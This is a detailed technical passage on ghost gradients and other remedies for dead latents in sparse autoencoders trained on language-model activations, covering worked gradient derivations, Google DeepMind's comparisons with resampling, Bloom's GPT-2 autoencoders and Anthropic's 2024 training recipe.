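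Jermyn and Templeton do not specify whether the residual inside G is also a constant. If it isn't, the ghost loss also trains the live latents, since they can reduce G by leaving a residual more like the ghost output. The calculations below treat the residual as constant, so the ghost loss trains only the dead latents.

One side effect is that the value of the ghost term doesn't show how quickly the dead latents are learning, or whether they are learning at all. In *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, the training report for the same SAEs, Bloom explains that the term is zero until the first latents qualify as dead and matches the reconstruction loss after that.

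### One dead latent, worked through

Suppose the residual is (3, 4), which has length 5, so R = 25. The only dead latent has the decoder vector (1, 0) and a pre-activation of −2.

Its ghost activation is exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, so the ghost output is (0.135, 0). Half the residual's length is 2.5, which makes s about 18.5 and the scaled output (2.5, 0). Subtracting this from the residual leaves (0.5, 4), so the ghost loss is 0.25 + 16 = 16.25. The rescaling factor q is 25/16.25, or about 1.54.

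The exponential is its own derivative, so with s held constant, a small rise in the pre-activation lengthens the scaled output in proportion to its current length. The gradient on the pre-activation, before rescaling, is therefore

−2 (r − su)·(su) = −2 (0.5 × 2.5 + 4 × 0) = −2.5

and about −3.85 after rescaling. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, the pre-activation rises. The reason is visible in the numbers. The residual extends 3 units in the latent's direction and the ghost output covers only 2.5 of them, so a slightly longer output would fit better.

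(Averaging the squared errors over the two entries, as Bricken and colleagues did, would halve R, G and the gradient before rescaling but leave q and the direction of the update unchanged.)

The gradient does not depend on the pre-activation's value, as long as only one latent is dead. A latent at −20 would have a far smaller ghost activation, but s would be larger to compensate, and the gradient would still be −2.5.

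### The 60-degree condition

The example works because the decoder vector happens to point roughly toward the residual. Jermyn and Templeton do not derive a general condition, but one follows from their formulas in two lines. Let θ be the angle between the decoder vector d and the residual. With one dead latent, the scaled output is (‖r‖/2) d, so the gradient on the pre-activation before rescaling is

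−2 (r − (‖r‖/2) d)·((‖r‖/2) d) = −‖r‖² (cos θ − ½)

In the example cos θ is 3/5, and −25 × (0.6 − 0.5) gives −2.5 again.

The pre-activation therefore rises only on inputs where the cosine is above ½, meaning the decoder vector lies within 60 degrees of the residual, and falls on all others. The best length for an output along d is the length of the residual's projection onto d, which is ‖r‖ cos θ, but step 4 always sets the length to ‖r‖/2. If the cosine is below ½, this is too long, and reducing the latent's contribution shrinks the error.

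The table gives the gradients for several cosines, as multiples of ‖r‖², for an implementation that computes s and q separately for each input.

| Cosine | Ghost loss | Gradient before rescaling | q | Gradient after rescaling | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 4 | −2 | rises |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | −0.1 | 1.54 | −0.15 | rises |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | unchanged |
| 0 | 1.25 | +0.5 | 0.8 | +0.4 | falls |
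| −1 | 2.25 | +1.5 | 0.44 | +0.67 | falls |

Jermyn and Templeton give no reason for the rescaling in step 6, but the table shows that it usefully gives more weight to good matches, quadrupling the gradient where the decoder vector fits perfectly and shrinking it where the fit is poor. The overall size of the ghost loss probably matters less. A dead latent's own weights have no other source of gradient, and Adam adjusts for the size of recent gradients, so doubling the ghost loss would hardly change how fast those weights move.

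The two-neuron example from earlier is the best case. Its dead latent has the decoder vector (0, 1), and the input (0, 2) leaves the residual (0, 2), so the cosine is 1 and the rescaled gradient is −8. With both biases held at zero, each plain gradient step at a learning rate of 0.01 raises the pre-activation on that input by 0.32. The pre-activation climbs from −1.6 to 0 in five steps, and the latent fires after the sixth.

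Most dead latents start with a cosine to the residual far below ½. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a random decoder vector and a given residual is typically about 0.04, so ½ is more than eleven standard deviations from the mean. On practically every input, the ghost gradient would push down the pre-activation of a lone dead latent that never learned a useful direction.

This is hard to reconcile with Jermyn and Templeton's argument that, because the scaled output is shorter than the residual, the model "tends to receive a gradient signal to increase the pre-activations". That would be true if the two vectors pointed the same way, but if they are perpendicular, lengthening the output only increases the error, however short the output is. In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), Senthooran Rajamanoharan more carefully describes dead latents' pre-activations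 as increasing only if the latent would be useful.

### How the decoder vector turns

Ghost gradients can still revive badly aligned latents, because the ghost loss trains their decoder vectors too. For a single dead latent, the gradient on the decoder vector d before rescaling is −‖r‖(r − su), so a gradient step adds some of the unexplained part of the residual to d. The SAE then restores d to length one, so the net effect is always to turn d toward the residual. This happens even on inputs where the pre-activation falls, unless d points exactly opposite the residual, in which case it doesn't turn.

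In the worked example, the rescaled gradient on the decoder vector is about (−3.85, −30.8). One step at a learning rate of 0.01 changes the vector from (1, 0) to (1.04, 0.31), or (0.96, 0.28) after rescaling to length one. Its cosine with the residual rises from 0.6 to 0.80, and the next step pushes the pre-activation up several times more strongly.

If the residual is instead (0, 5), at a right angle to the decoder vector, the rescaled gradient on the pre-activation is +10, so the latent moves away from firing. If training repeated this input, the cosine between the two vectors would rise from 0 to 0.22, then 0.45, then 0.68. The pre-activation would fall for three steps and rise from the fourth on. Under these artificial conditions, the latent becomes useful before it becomes active, the reverse of the order in ordinary training.

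Real inputs don't repeat like this. Each one leaves a different residual and pushes the decoder vector in a different direction, so the vector can settle only on a direction that many residuals share. A lone dead latent is also poor at specializing. Its pre-activation cancels out of the gradient, so an input that almost makes it fire has no more influence than one that leaves it far below zero. The latent is therefore likely to learn common errors rather than rare concepts.

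One common error comes from the L1 penalty, which makes activations smaller than they would otherwise be, as Anthropic described in February 2024. The reconstruction is then too small along directions that the SAE already represents, so part of the residual points along those directions. A dead latent that learns to match that part may come back as a near-copy of a live one. Jermyn and Templeton reported nothing about duplicates, so it is unknown how often this happened in their SAEs.

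### Many dead latents at once

The condition is looser when many latents are dead, which is the usual situation. They share one ghost output u, and the gradient on latent i's pre-activation, before rescaling, becomes

−2 s exp(zᵢ) dᵢ·(r − su)

The pre-activation now rises if the cosine between dᵢ and the residual is more than half the cosine between dᵢ and u. If only one latent is dead, its decoder vector points exactly along u, so the cosine between them is 1 and the threshold is ½. With a thousand dead latents, each one contributes little to u, so the threshold is much lower.

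Suppose that the decoder vectors are random directions in 512 dimensions, that all the ghost activations are equal, and that the residual is unrelated to any of them. The rough figures are then:

| Dead latents | Average threshold for the cosine | Chance that a latent's pre-activation rises on an input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | practically zero |
| 10 | 0.16 | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 16% |
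| 1,000 | 0.016 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 46% |

Even with 10,000 dead latents, ghost gradients at first lower more of the dead latents' pre-activations than they raise, and their combined push is also downward. The gradients on these pre-activations sum to exactly −‖r‖² (cos φ − ½), where φ is the angle between the combined ghost output and the residual. The combined push is upward only if φ is below 60 degrees, and for a sum of random directions φ is much larger.

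A dead latent can revive even while its average pre-activation falls, because it only needs a pre-activation above zero on some inputs. The encoder vector moves toward inputs on which the latent would help and away from the others, so the latent becomes more selective. The exponential strengthens this effect, since a latent's share of the ghost output is largest on inputs where its pre-activation is high compared with those of other dead latents. This selectivity may be an advantage over resampling, whose new latents start out far too unselective.

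As latents revive, the threshold rises for those still dead. Their gradients also grow, because step 4 divides the same total length among fewer latents. Google DeepMind modified the method because of this property. Jermyn and Templeton often ended up with no dead latents, although the higher threshold might seem likely to keep a few dead despite their large gradients. If their implementation followed the published steps, the decoder vectors must usually have turned far enough in time.

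### What Jermyn and Templeton reported

Jermyn and Templeton wrote that ghost gradients worked significantly better than resampling and left very few dead latents, often none. SAEs trained this way performed as well as resampled ones, or better, with the same number of live latents. An SAE with more live latents should reconstruct better for that reason alone. Matching the number removes this advantage, so the claim is that the revived latents were at least as good as those that resampling produced.

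The method required a second pass through the SAE, which by their estimate roughly doubled the compute. They argued that this was often worthwhile because the share of dead latents grows with the size of the SAE. In very large SAEs, more than half of the latents could easily be dead, even with resampling.

Ghost gradients save compute only if resampling would leave more than half of the latents dead. Suppose a resampled SAE has 1 million latents, of which a fraction p are dead. An SAE with ghost gradients and no dead latents needs only (1 − p) million latents to match it, but each takes twice as much compute to train. It uses less compute overall if 2(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1/2. If 65% of the latents were dead, the smaller SAE would use 30% less compute. This assumes that both SAEs train for the same number of steps and that ghost gradients leave no latents dead.

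The estimate of double the compute may be too high. Google DeepMind measured a 50% increase in the time for each SAE update, since only the decoder has to run twice. Total training time grew by about half that or less, because loading the data also takes time. At 50% more time per update, ghost gradients break even when a third of the latents are dead. The similar loss that Gao and colleagues introduced later in 2024 adds only about 10%, partly because it typically uses just 512 of the dead latents on each input.

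Jermyn and Templeton's evidence is thin. They published no tables or plots, and they did not name the models behind their claims or give the widths, L0 values or losses of any SAE. They did not test the exponential, the factor of ½ or the rescaling separately, so there is no way to tell which parts of the method matter. They also gave no figures on whether the revived latents were interpretable. That is a serious gap, since Nanda's SAE had no dead latents either, and 60% of its latents were still useless. The team had asked readers to treat everything in that issue as preliminary results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting, which seems the right weight to give these claims. (A month later it also disclosed a bug in the code behind them.)

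Jermyn and Templeton do not specify whether s and q are separate numbers for each token or single numbers for a whole batch, and the 60-degree condition depends on which they are. Take a batch of two inputs, both with residuals of length 5, and one dead latent with pre-activations of −1 and −3. If each input has its own s, the latent's scaled output is 2.5 on both, and its pre-activation rises wherever the cosine is above 0.5. If a single s makes the batch's outputs, taken together, half as long as its residuals, the scaled outputs are about 3.5 and 0.47. The cosine then has to exceed 0.70 on the first input, where the latent is closer to firing, but only 0.09 on the second. Scaling by batch therefore makes it easier to raise a pre-activation that is far below zero and harder to raise one that is close to zero.

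## Independent tests of ghost gradients

Jermyn and Templeton published no figures for ghost gradients, so other researchers had to test the method themselves. Two reports from early 2024 reached opposite conclusions. In February, Joseph Bloom credited ghost gradients with making SAE training on GPT-2 Small much faster. In April, Google DeepMind reported that ghost gradients did worse than resampling. DeepMind's report deserves far more weight because it compared the two methods directly and Bloom's code had the misplaced exponential.

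### The comparison with resampling

Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who wrote up the tests for Google DeepMind, compared four ways of training an SAE: no remedy for dead latents, resampling, the original ghost gradients, and a modified version. The team plotted loss recovered against L0 for each, which is a harder test than counting dead latents. One method beats another if its SAEs recover more of the loss at the same L0.

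The language models ranged from GELU-1L, a small one-layer model, to Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The team trained SAEs on three kinds of activations:

- MLP neurons, the neurons inside a layer's main block
- MLP outputs, which the block computes by multiplying its neurons by a weight matrix
- the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output (it has nothing to do with the SAE's residual)

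The original ghost gradients kept latents alive and did better than training with no remedy for dead latents, but they typically recovered less of the loss than resampling did at the same L0. The team's published plots don't include counts of dead latents, so it is unclear whether the ghost-gradient SAEs did worse than the resampled ones despite having more live latents.

### Why the share of dead latents matters

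To find the cause, Rajamanoharan differentiated the ghost loss and found that the gradient on each dead latent depends heavily on how many others are dead. The original method always scales the combined ghost output to half the length of the residual, and the ghost term to the size of the whole reconstruction loss. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, 16 dead ones therefore produce as large a ghost loss as 16,000 would, and each receives a much larger gradient. Rajamanoharan saw no reason why reviving a latent should take a larger gradient when fewer others are dead.

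The fix was to multiply the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead. This factor matters most when the method is working and only a few dead latents remain. With 16 dead latents out of 16,384, it cuts the ghost term to about a thousandth of the reconstruction loss, while with 90% of latents dead, it cuts the term by only 10%.

The table shows the typical size of the gradient on one dead latent's pre-activation, relative to the gradient when only one latent is dead. It assumes random decoder vectors in 512 dimensions, equal ghost activations and a residual unrelated to any of them.

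| Dead latents | Original method | Multiplied by the fraction dead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0033 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 9.9 |

Rajamanoharan described the original gradient as inversely proportional to the number of dead latents. Under these assumptions, that is nearly exact when few latents are dead, but the gradient shrinks more slowly once there are hundreds. A latent's gradient then depends mainly on how its decoder vector happens to overlap with the residual and with the other latents' output, and this overlap doesn't shrink as more latents die. The factor overcorrects in that range, but it still reduces a thousandfold variation to a tenfold one. Rajamanoharan thought a more principled fix probably existed.

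The reason the fix improves the finished SAE is less obvious. While a latent is dead, Adam largely cancels out the size of the ghost loss, so the difference may show up only when the latent revives. If its ghost gradients were a thousand times larger than the ordinary gradients that replace them, Adam's average of squared gradients would start a million times too high and, with the usual settings, would take nearly 14,000 steps to come down. For much of that time the revived latent would barely learn. The fix might also act through the shared bias b, which can receive gradients from both losses. An oversized ghost term could pull b away from the value that suits the live latents. Rajamanoharan did not test either explanation.

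On GELU-1L's MLP neurons, the scaled version was clearly better than the original and came reasonably close to resampling at useful values of L0. On larger models it consistently beat the original and performed about as well as resampling, especially at an L0 between 20 and 100. The published plots for Pythia 2.8B cover the MLP outputs and the residual stream at layer 16, and show the rise in the language model's loss instead of loss recovered. Deleting one MLP layer from a deep model usually does little damage, while deleting the residual stream ruins its predictions, so the same loss recovered can correspond to very different increases in loss at the two sites.

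The team also tried removing the step that scales the ghost loss to equal the reconstruction loss. This made little difference as long as they kept the factor for dead latents. The step gives extra weight to badly reconstructed inputs, but the ghost loss already favors them because it grows with the square of the residual's length. The step also strengthens the gradient for well-aligned latents, and the result suggests that this effect was not important in practice either.

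### Marking every latent as dead

A bug at Anthropic provides further evidence for Rajamanoharan's diagnosis. In February 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its code had marked every latent as dead for an unspecified number of steps at the start of training. Surprisingly, fixing the bug made the training loss worse, even excluding the ghost loss.

Rajamanoharan reproduced the effect deliberately on GELU-1L's MLP outputs, varying K from 0 to 100,000 steps. At 4,096 activation vectors per step, the largest value of K covers about 410 million vectors. The original method improved steadily as K increased, while the scaled version stayed about the same.

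Rajamanoharan conjectured that marking every latent as dead spreads the ghost loss over the whole SAE, so each latent gets a smaller push. This would explain why the change helped the original method, whose pushes are too strong when few latents are dead, but not the scaled version, which had already reduced them.

### Diverging runs and other findings

Some of the team's ghost-gradient runs diverged, including some with the scaled version. The team traced the problem to latents that the code had flagged as dead but that occasionally fired strongly. Ghost gradients replace the ReLU with an exponential for latents flagged as dead, so a pre-activation of 10 produces an activation of about 22,000 instead of 10.

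The published method doesn't specify whether to scale the ghost output separately for each input or once for the whole batch, and the problem this causes depends on that choice. Suppose a batch of 4,096 inputs with equally long residuals is scaled together, and the only flagged latent has a pre-activation of −3 on every input except one, where it fires at 10. Almost all of the ghost output then falls on that one input, where it is 32 times as long as the residual and makes the squared error about a thousand times the normal one. Scaling each input separately would prevent this, but a pre-activation above about 88 would still overflow 32-bit arithmetic.

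To fix this, the team replaced exp(z) with exp(min(z, 0)), which never exceeds one. This changes nothing for a truly dead latent, whose pre-activation is always negative. If a flagged latent fires, the capped function is flat, so the ghost loss gives its encoder vector no gradient on that input. The team saw no more divergence of this kind. Bloom's code had the same weakness, because its faulty activation also grew exponentially above zero. Bloom's training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, mentions "very strange oscillations" during training, although Bloom did not identify their cause and saw no harm to the finished SAEs.

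Ghost gradients could also fail when the L1 penalty was very weak, while resampling reliably converged. Rajamanoharan guessed that without much pressure for sparsity, about 1,000 latents that fire on everything are enough for near-perfect loss recovered, and that the ghost loss works against this solution by pushing all the other latents to stay alive. This matters little in practice, because such SAEs have too high an L0 to be interpretable.

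The ranking depended on the choice of activations, with resampling doing comparatively better on MLP neurons and ghost gradients on MLP outputs. The team found this odd, because the outputs are only a linear transformation of the neurons plus a constant, and suspected that it had not tuned the training settings well enough for each site. If so, the small differences between resampling and scaled ghost gradients may also come from tuning.

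Switching ghost gradients off partway through training did little harm to the results, so researchers might be able to avoid some of the 50% increase in time per update.

Google DeepMind kept resampling as its default because it saw no compelling reason to switch to ghost gradients, though it thought further improvements to them could change its mind. It also warned that it expected some of the update's findings to be wrong. Dead latents remained a problem. In another part of the same update, on steering language models, Google DeepMind used SAEs with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 XL and noted that most were dead.

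A survey from the following month, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), cites Rajamanoharan's tests among results that found ghost gradients "suboptimal". That describes the original method fairly but leaves out the scaled version, which roughly tied with resampling.

### Bloom's GPT-2 autoencoders

Bloom's positive report, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, compares a run with three resamplings to a run with ghost gradients. The two runs had similar variance explained, L0 and loss recovered, but the ghost gradients run was much shorter.

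| | Resampling | Ghost gradients | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 50,000 | 25,000 | 2 times |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 300 million | 3.3 times |
| Latents × tokens | 50 trillion | 7.5 trillion | 6.7 times |
| Training time | 20 hours | 3 hours | 6.7 times |

The number of latents times the number of tokens, a rough measure of compute, fell by the same factor as the training time, so the second run was no faster per unit of compute. Elsewhere the post gives the earlier run's training time as "12+ hours". If that figure is more accurate, the second run was slower per unit of compute, as expected, since ghost gradients add a second pass through the decoder.

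Bloom got similar quality from half the latents and less than a third of the data. Bloom's explanation was that the loss no longer had to settle after each resampling, and that a smaller SAE with few dead latents can have as many live ones as a larger SAE with many dead ones. Both are plausible, but Bloom had made two other changes at about the same time and had not tested them separately. One was raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training, which Conmy had found keeps latents alive. The other was initializing the shared bias at the geometric median of the activations, as Bricken and colleagues had recommended. This seemed to prevent latents that fire on a large share of tokens. Such latents had made some of Bloom's earlier SAEs look better than they were.

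The misplaced exponential is a more serious problem for the comparison because it left dead latents' encoder vectors without a gradient. Bloom therefore in effect compared resampling against using no remedy. The results suggest that SAEs of this size need little help preventing dead latents in the later layers of GPT-2 Small, where almost no latents died. Simon and colleagues later found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 with a different type of SAE, which supports this interpretation.

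The quality measurements are also limited to short passages. A commenter who evaluated the layer 1 SAE got a language-model loss of 5.95, while Bloom had reported 3.33 and the unmodified model scores about 3.3. The commenter had used longer passages than Bloom. On passages of up to 128 tokens, the length Bloom had trained on, the commenter reproduced Bloom's figures, but on longer ones the reconstructions were much worse.

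Bloom corrected the post soon after publishing it, but the model card for the released SAEs, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, still gives ghost gradients as the method for avoiding dead neurons.

### Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind disagreed

Bloom's result can be explained, but Anthropic's and Rajamanoharan's results still conflict. The size of the language model doesn't explain the difference. In February, Anthropic described ghost gradients as a big improvement on one-layer models but saw little difference on larger ones, whereas Rajamanoharan found that the original method performed worse than resampling even on a one-layer model. The type of activation probably doesn't explain it either, because Anthropic's published one-layer work used MLP neurons, where Rajamanoharan found resampling comparatively strong.

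Anthropic's bug is the best candidate explanation for the gap. If the bug was already in the code behind the January results, Anthropic was testing a version that Rajamanoharan later found to be better than the published one. This would explain at least part of the gap, but Anthropic did not report how the corrected version compared with resampling.

The two teams may also have compared ghost gradients with different versions of resampling. Conmy, a member of the DeepMind team, had found that temporarily cutting the learning rate after each resampling improves the result. If the team used this trick in its tests, its baseline was stronger than Anthropic's. The teams also used different measures. DeepMind compared loss recovered at equal L0, while Jermyn and Templeton compared SAEs with the same number of live latents, and Anthropic judged its bug fix by training loss, which combines reconstruction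 error and the L1 penalty.

A footnote in Rajamanoharan's write-up suggests another possible cause. It describes the ghost output as half as long as the SAE's input, while Jermyn and Templeton make it half as long as the residual. If the code did what the footnote describes, the ghost output would usually be far too long. A lone dead latent's pre-activation could never rise on an input whose residual is less than half as long as the input (a squared error below 25% of the input's squared length). An error this large seems unlikely, because the team's ghost gradients did keep latents alive and the footnote may be loosely worded. But mistakes in implementing the method were common. Anthropic and Bloom each made one, and *A note on ghost grads* corrects another.

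### A later test on other kinds of models

Simon and colleagues tested ghost gradients in 2026 on SAEs with 8,192 latents, a ReLU and an L1 penalty. They trained each SAE for 100,000 steps and varied the L1 coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.1. Ghost gradients helped somewhat on some models when training killed latents, for example because the penalty was strong. They did not help when the language model's activations had a large constant offset, which can leave many latents with negative pre-activations before training begins.

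Simon and colleagues suspect that the exponential is the cause, because it is tiny for a pre-activation far below zero and so produces a tiny gradient. This can't fully explain the problem in the method as published, since the scaling step compensates for a small combined output. But scaling preserves the ratios between latents, so one with a pre-activation of −20 still contributes about 66 million times less than one at −2. Below about −104, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the exponential to exactly zero, and scaling cannot restore the gradient.

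## Why Anthropic dropped both methods

By the time Google DeepMind published its tests in April 2024, Anthropic had stopped seeing any benefit from ghost gradients. In its monthly research notes, the team reported doubts about them in February, reported in March that they no longer helped, and in April published a training recipe that used neither ghost gradients nor resampling.

### February: a bug and a narrower claim

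In its February note, Anthropic disclosed the bug described in the previous section, which had flagged every latent as dead at the start of training. Removing the bug had made the training loss worse. Rajamanoharan's version of the experiment counts against one possible explanation, that the bug kept latents from getting stuck early in training, when, by Anthropic's account, the L1 penalty does the most damage. The bug could have had this effect because the ghost loss gives a flagged latent a gradient even on inputs where it is silent. But Rajamanoharan found that the bug did not improve results when the ghost loss was scaled by the fraction of dead latents, even though that fraction is one while every latent is flagged, so the scaled loss offers the same protection as the original.

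In the same note, the team narrowed the January claim to one-layer models because early experiments on larger models had shown little difference. The team was unsure whether that would change as it adjusted other settings. It had tried a few variations but did not think it understood why or when the method worked, and it expected there were better ways to handle dying latents. It published no death rates for either group of models, so it is unclear whether ghost gradients failed to revive latents on the larger models or revived them without improving the loss.

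### March: what Anthropic withdrew

In March, Anthropic reported that other changes to its training process, including bug fixes, had lowered its training losses. After these changes, several of its earlier interventions no longer gave meaningful improvements. Anthropic later named three of them in notes added to its older posts: ghost gradients, pruning (removing latents) and a change to Adam's beta1 setting. Beta1 controls how much weight past gradients have in Adam's running average. When it is zero, Adam uses only the current gradient in place of that average.

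Anthropic withdrew the claim that ghost gradients improved its current training process, but not the January finding that they beat resampling under the old process or the February finding about one-layer models. In March, it wrote that the interventions "were improvements to the training process we used at the time". Anthropic did not report that ghost gradients did any harm.

An intervention that makes no difference in one lab's training recipe can still help in another's. Google DeepMind found that setting beta1 to zero sometimes helped and never hurt, so it made zero the default, even though it knew that Anthropic no longer saw a difference. The same may be true of ghost gradients. The March note doesn't show that dead latents need no remedy in SAEs still trained the 2023 way.

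The March note did not say which changes had made ghost gradients redundant, because the team wanted to vet them first.

### April: a recipe without either method

Anthropic said it left both methods out of the recipe it published in April because less than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training. A latent counted as dead if it had not fired for 10 million samples. The team also reported no improvement in loss from either method, but said that resampling "low value" latents might still help.

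Anthropic's team generally favored a change if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or if it left the loss about the same and made training simpler. Once resampling and ghost gradients stopped lowering the loss, removing them met the second standard. The team acknowledged that this approach was limited, since an SAE with a low loss is not necessarily interpretable.

The table compares the main settings with those of 2023.

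| | October 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of decoder vectors | Fixed at 1 | Free, starting between 0.05 and 1 |
| Sparsity penalty | λ Σᵢ fᵢ | λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ |
| Bias subtracted from the input | Yes | No |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 200,000 by default |
| Remedy for dead latents | Resampling, four times | None |

The April recipe also includes these settings:

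- Each encoder vector starts out equal to its decoder vector (transposed initialization), and all biases start at zero.
- The coefficient λ rises from zero to its final value, 5 by default, over the first 5% of training.
- The learning rate, 0.00005 by default, falls to zero over the last 20% of training.
- If the gradient over all weights is longer than 1, the training code shortens it to 1 (gradient clipping).
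- A single constant rescales the inputs so that their average length is √n, where n is the number of entries in each.

Anthropic reported that with these settings the loss kept falling as SAEs grew to several million latents, on language models of various sizes. Wide SAEs trained with the 2023 method often had a higher loss, many dead latents or many near-identical ones.

The team believed that the new treatment of decoder lengths was its most important change. An appendix to *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls it, slightly more cautiously, "one of the bigger improvements". Both judgments are about the overall quality of the SAE, and the April work aimed only to lower the loss, so neither is a claim that this change kept latents alive. The team said it had not ablated every decision, and it published no death rates for individual changes, so the following explanation of the low death rate is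 inference.

### How the new recipe could keep latents alive

Multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder vector in the penalty stops an SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors. In 2023, fixing the length of the decoder vectors prevented this. A latent with an activation of 4 and a decoder vector of length 0.5 adds 2λ to the penalty, and it still adds 2λ if its activation is halved and the vector's length is doubled.

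Rescaling an SAE trained this way so that its decoder vectors have length one therefore doesn't change its outputs or its loss. Anthropic does this after training to simplify its analysis. Training this way doesn't change which SAEs are possible or how the loss ranks them, so it can affect the result only by changing the path that training takes.

Latents probably learn new directions faster as a result. Under a steady gradient, Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate per step, regardless of the gradient's size. At the default learning rate, a decoder vector of length 1 in 512 dimensions can turn by at most about 0.06 degrees per step, while one of length 0.1 can turn by 0.65 degrees. If latents die because the penalty stops them from activating before they learn a useful direction, as Anthropic suggested in February, turning ten times as fast should prevent some of them from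 dying.

Letting the decoder vector's length vary also gives training a second way to reduce a useless latent's contribution. With a fixed length, training can only lower the latent's activation, which eventually stops it from firing. If the decoder vector can shrink as well, the latent may keep firing while contributing almost nothing to the reconstruction, and it gets a gradient as long as it fires. This delays the latent's death but doesn't rule it out, because training still lowers the activation too.

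It also means a count of dead latents could make the new recipe look better than it is. A latent that fires counts as alive by Anthropic's definition, even if its decoder vector has nearly zero length and it contributes almost nothing. Anthropic did not report how many such latents its SAEs had.

Google DeepMind tested a related change from Anthropic's February list, which let decoder lengths fall below one without changing the penalty. With a little weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero), the lengths split into a group near one and a lower group, and this split roughly matched how useful the latents were. The SAEs performed no better or worse. So if letting the lengths vary helps, it probably helps only in combination with the new penalty.

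Transposed initialization and the gradual penalty are the most natural candidates, because both act at the start of training, when an untrained latent is most at risk. An update raises a latent's activation only if the residual extends more than λ/2 along the latent's decoder direction. If the SAE reconstructs very little at the start of training, the residual is close to the whole input. Because of the input scaling, an input typically extends about 1 unit along a random direction, whatever the number of dimensions.

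If a latent's encoder and decoder vectors are parallel, it fires only on inputs that its decoder vector points toward, but if they are unrelated, the decoder vector is as likely to point away from the input as toward it. The table shows how often training would raise a new latent's activation when it fires, assuming random directions.

| Starting weights | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
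| Encoder and decoder unrelated | 50% | 31% | 0.6% |
| Encoder and decoder parallel | 100% | 62% | 1.2% |

With the full penalty from the first step, training would suppress a new latent on about 99% of its firings, however the weights were initialized. With no penalty and weights that started parallel, training would never suppress the latent. In a run of 200,000 steps, λ reaches 1 at step 2,000 and its full value of 5 at step 10,000, so latents have thousands of steps to learn a direction before the penalty reaches full strength.

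Other groups' results support the same conclusion. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no problem with dead latents on artificial data when they raised the L1 coefficient gradually, and Gao and colleagues later listed transposed initialization as one of two important steps for preventing dead latents. The evidence for preventing dead latents is therefore stronger for these two settings than for the decoder lengths.

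Transposed initialization can make the initial reconstruction too large in wide SAEs. If m latents start with parallel encoder and decoder vectors of length c, about half of them fire on any input, and together they produce a reconstruction of roughly mc²/(2n) times the input, where n is the input dimension. With 512 dimensions and a length of 0.1, this factor is 1.3 for 131,072 latents and 41 for 4 million. When the factor exceeds 1, the residual points away from the input, and training pushes down every latent that fires. Anthropic noticed that the initial loss grew with the number of latents, warned that this might cause problems in very wide SAEs, and said that its initialization probably needed improvement. It did not say whether the problem killed latents, and the weights may well shrink quickly enough to prevent that.

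In the 2023 design, the shared bias b was also applied before the encoder, so a dead latent could recover if b moved in the right direction. The April recipe uses its decoder bias only in the output, so a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input cannot recover. A low death rate under this recipe must therefore come from preventing deaths.

Dropping the subtraction may also keep some latents from dying. According to the February note, the subtraction produced a nearly constant input that latents could use as a second negative bias. Google DeepMind pointed out that SAEs can represent exactly the same functions with or without the subtraction, so any effect must come from the training dynamics. In its tests, removing the subtraction made SAEs slightly worse or left them about the same, depending on beta1.

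With the recipe's Adam settings, a single gradient far larger than a weight's recent ones can move that weight by a total of up to 32 times the learning rate over the next few dozen steps. Such a gradient can come from an unusual batch, or from a latent firing for the first time in thousands of steps. Either could push a latent below zero on every input.

Gradient clipping limits the damage from an unusual batch. Anthropic linked it to the large initial loss and thought a better initialization might make it unnecessary. Lowering the learning rate makes every step smaller, including those of rarely firing latents, and Bricken and colleagues and Conmy had both found fewer dead latents at lower rates. But the decay starts only after 80% of training, so it can prevent late deaths but not the early ones that Anthropic thought were the main problem. Marks and Mueller had dealt with early deaths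 by starting with a low learning rate and raising it, but Anthropic did not list this among its settings. The gradual penalty may also prevent early deaths.

Input scaling probably has no direct effect on dead latents. Anthropic introduced it so that a given λ would have the same strength for different language models. Without it, a λ that works on one model could be several times too strong on another and leave many latents dead.

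The April batches are a half or a quarter of the 2023 size, which should increase the number of dead latents, because Bricken and colleagues had linked small batches to more of them. They had also linked dead latents to too many training steps, so the shorter training should reduce the number.

### The recipe at 34 million latents

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the April recipe to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with λ at 5. In their SAE with 1 million latents, 2% were dead, close to the April figure, but the share rose to 35% with 4 million latents and 65% with 34 million. The April and May figures both measure dead latents over a window of 10 million tokens, so a change of definition does not explain the rise.

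The results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April statement that it had reached several million latents "without issues", since 35% of latents were dead in the SAE with 4 million. The team was probably judging by the loss, which can keep falling while a growing share of latents die. The detailed results it published in April were all for SAEs with 131,072 latents on small models, and it did not say which SAEs the figure of less than 1% covered.

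Templeton and colleagues did not explain the high death rates. They wrote only that improving the training procedure might reduce the number of dead latents in future.

Some of these latents were probably rare rather than dead. The paper compares how often a concept appears in the training data with whether an SAE has a latent for it. The chance of finding one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, or about once in 12 million tokens for the largest SAE. A latent that fires this rarely has a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the test would have counted many of the rarest working latents as dead.

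Rarity can't explain the dead latents in the middle SAE, though. The largest SAE had 11.7 million latents that fired within the same number of tokens, so at least that many directions were common enough to pass the test. The middle SAE had only 4.2 million latents, yet 1.5 million of them were dead.

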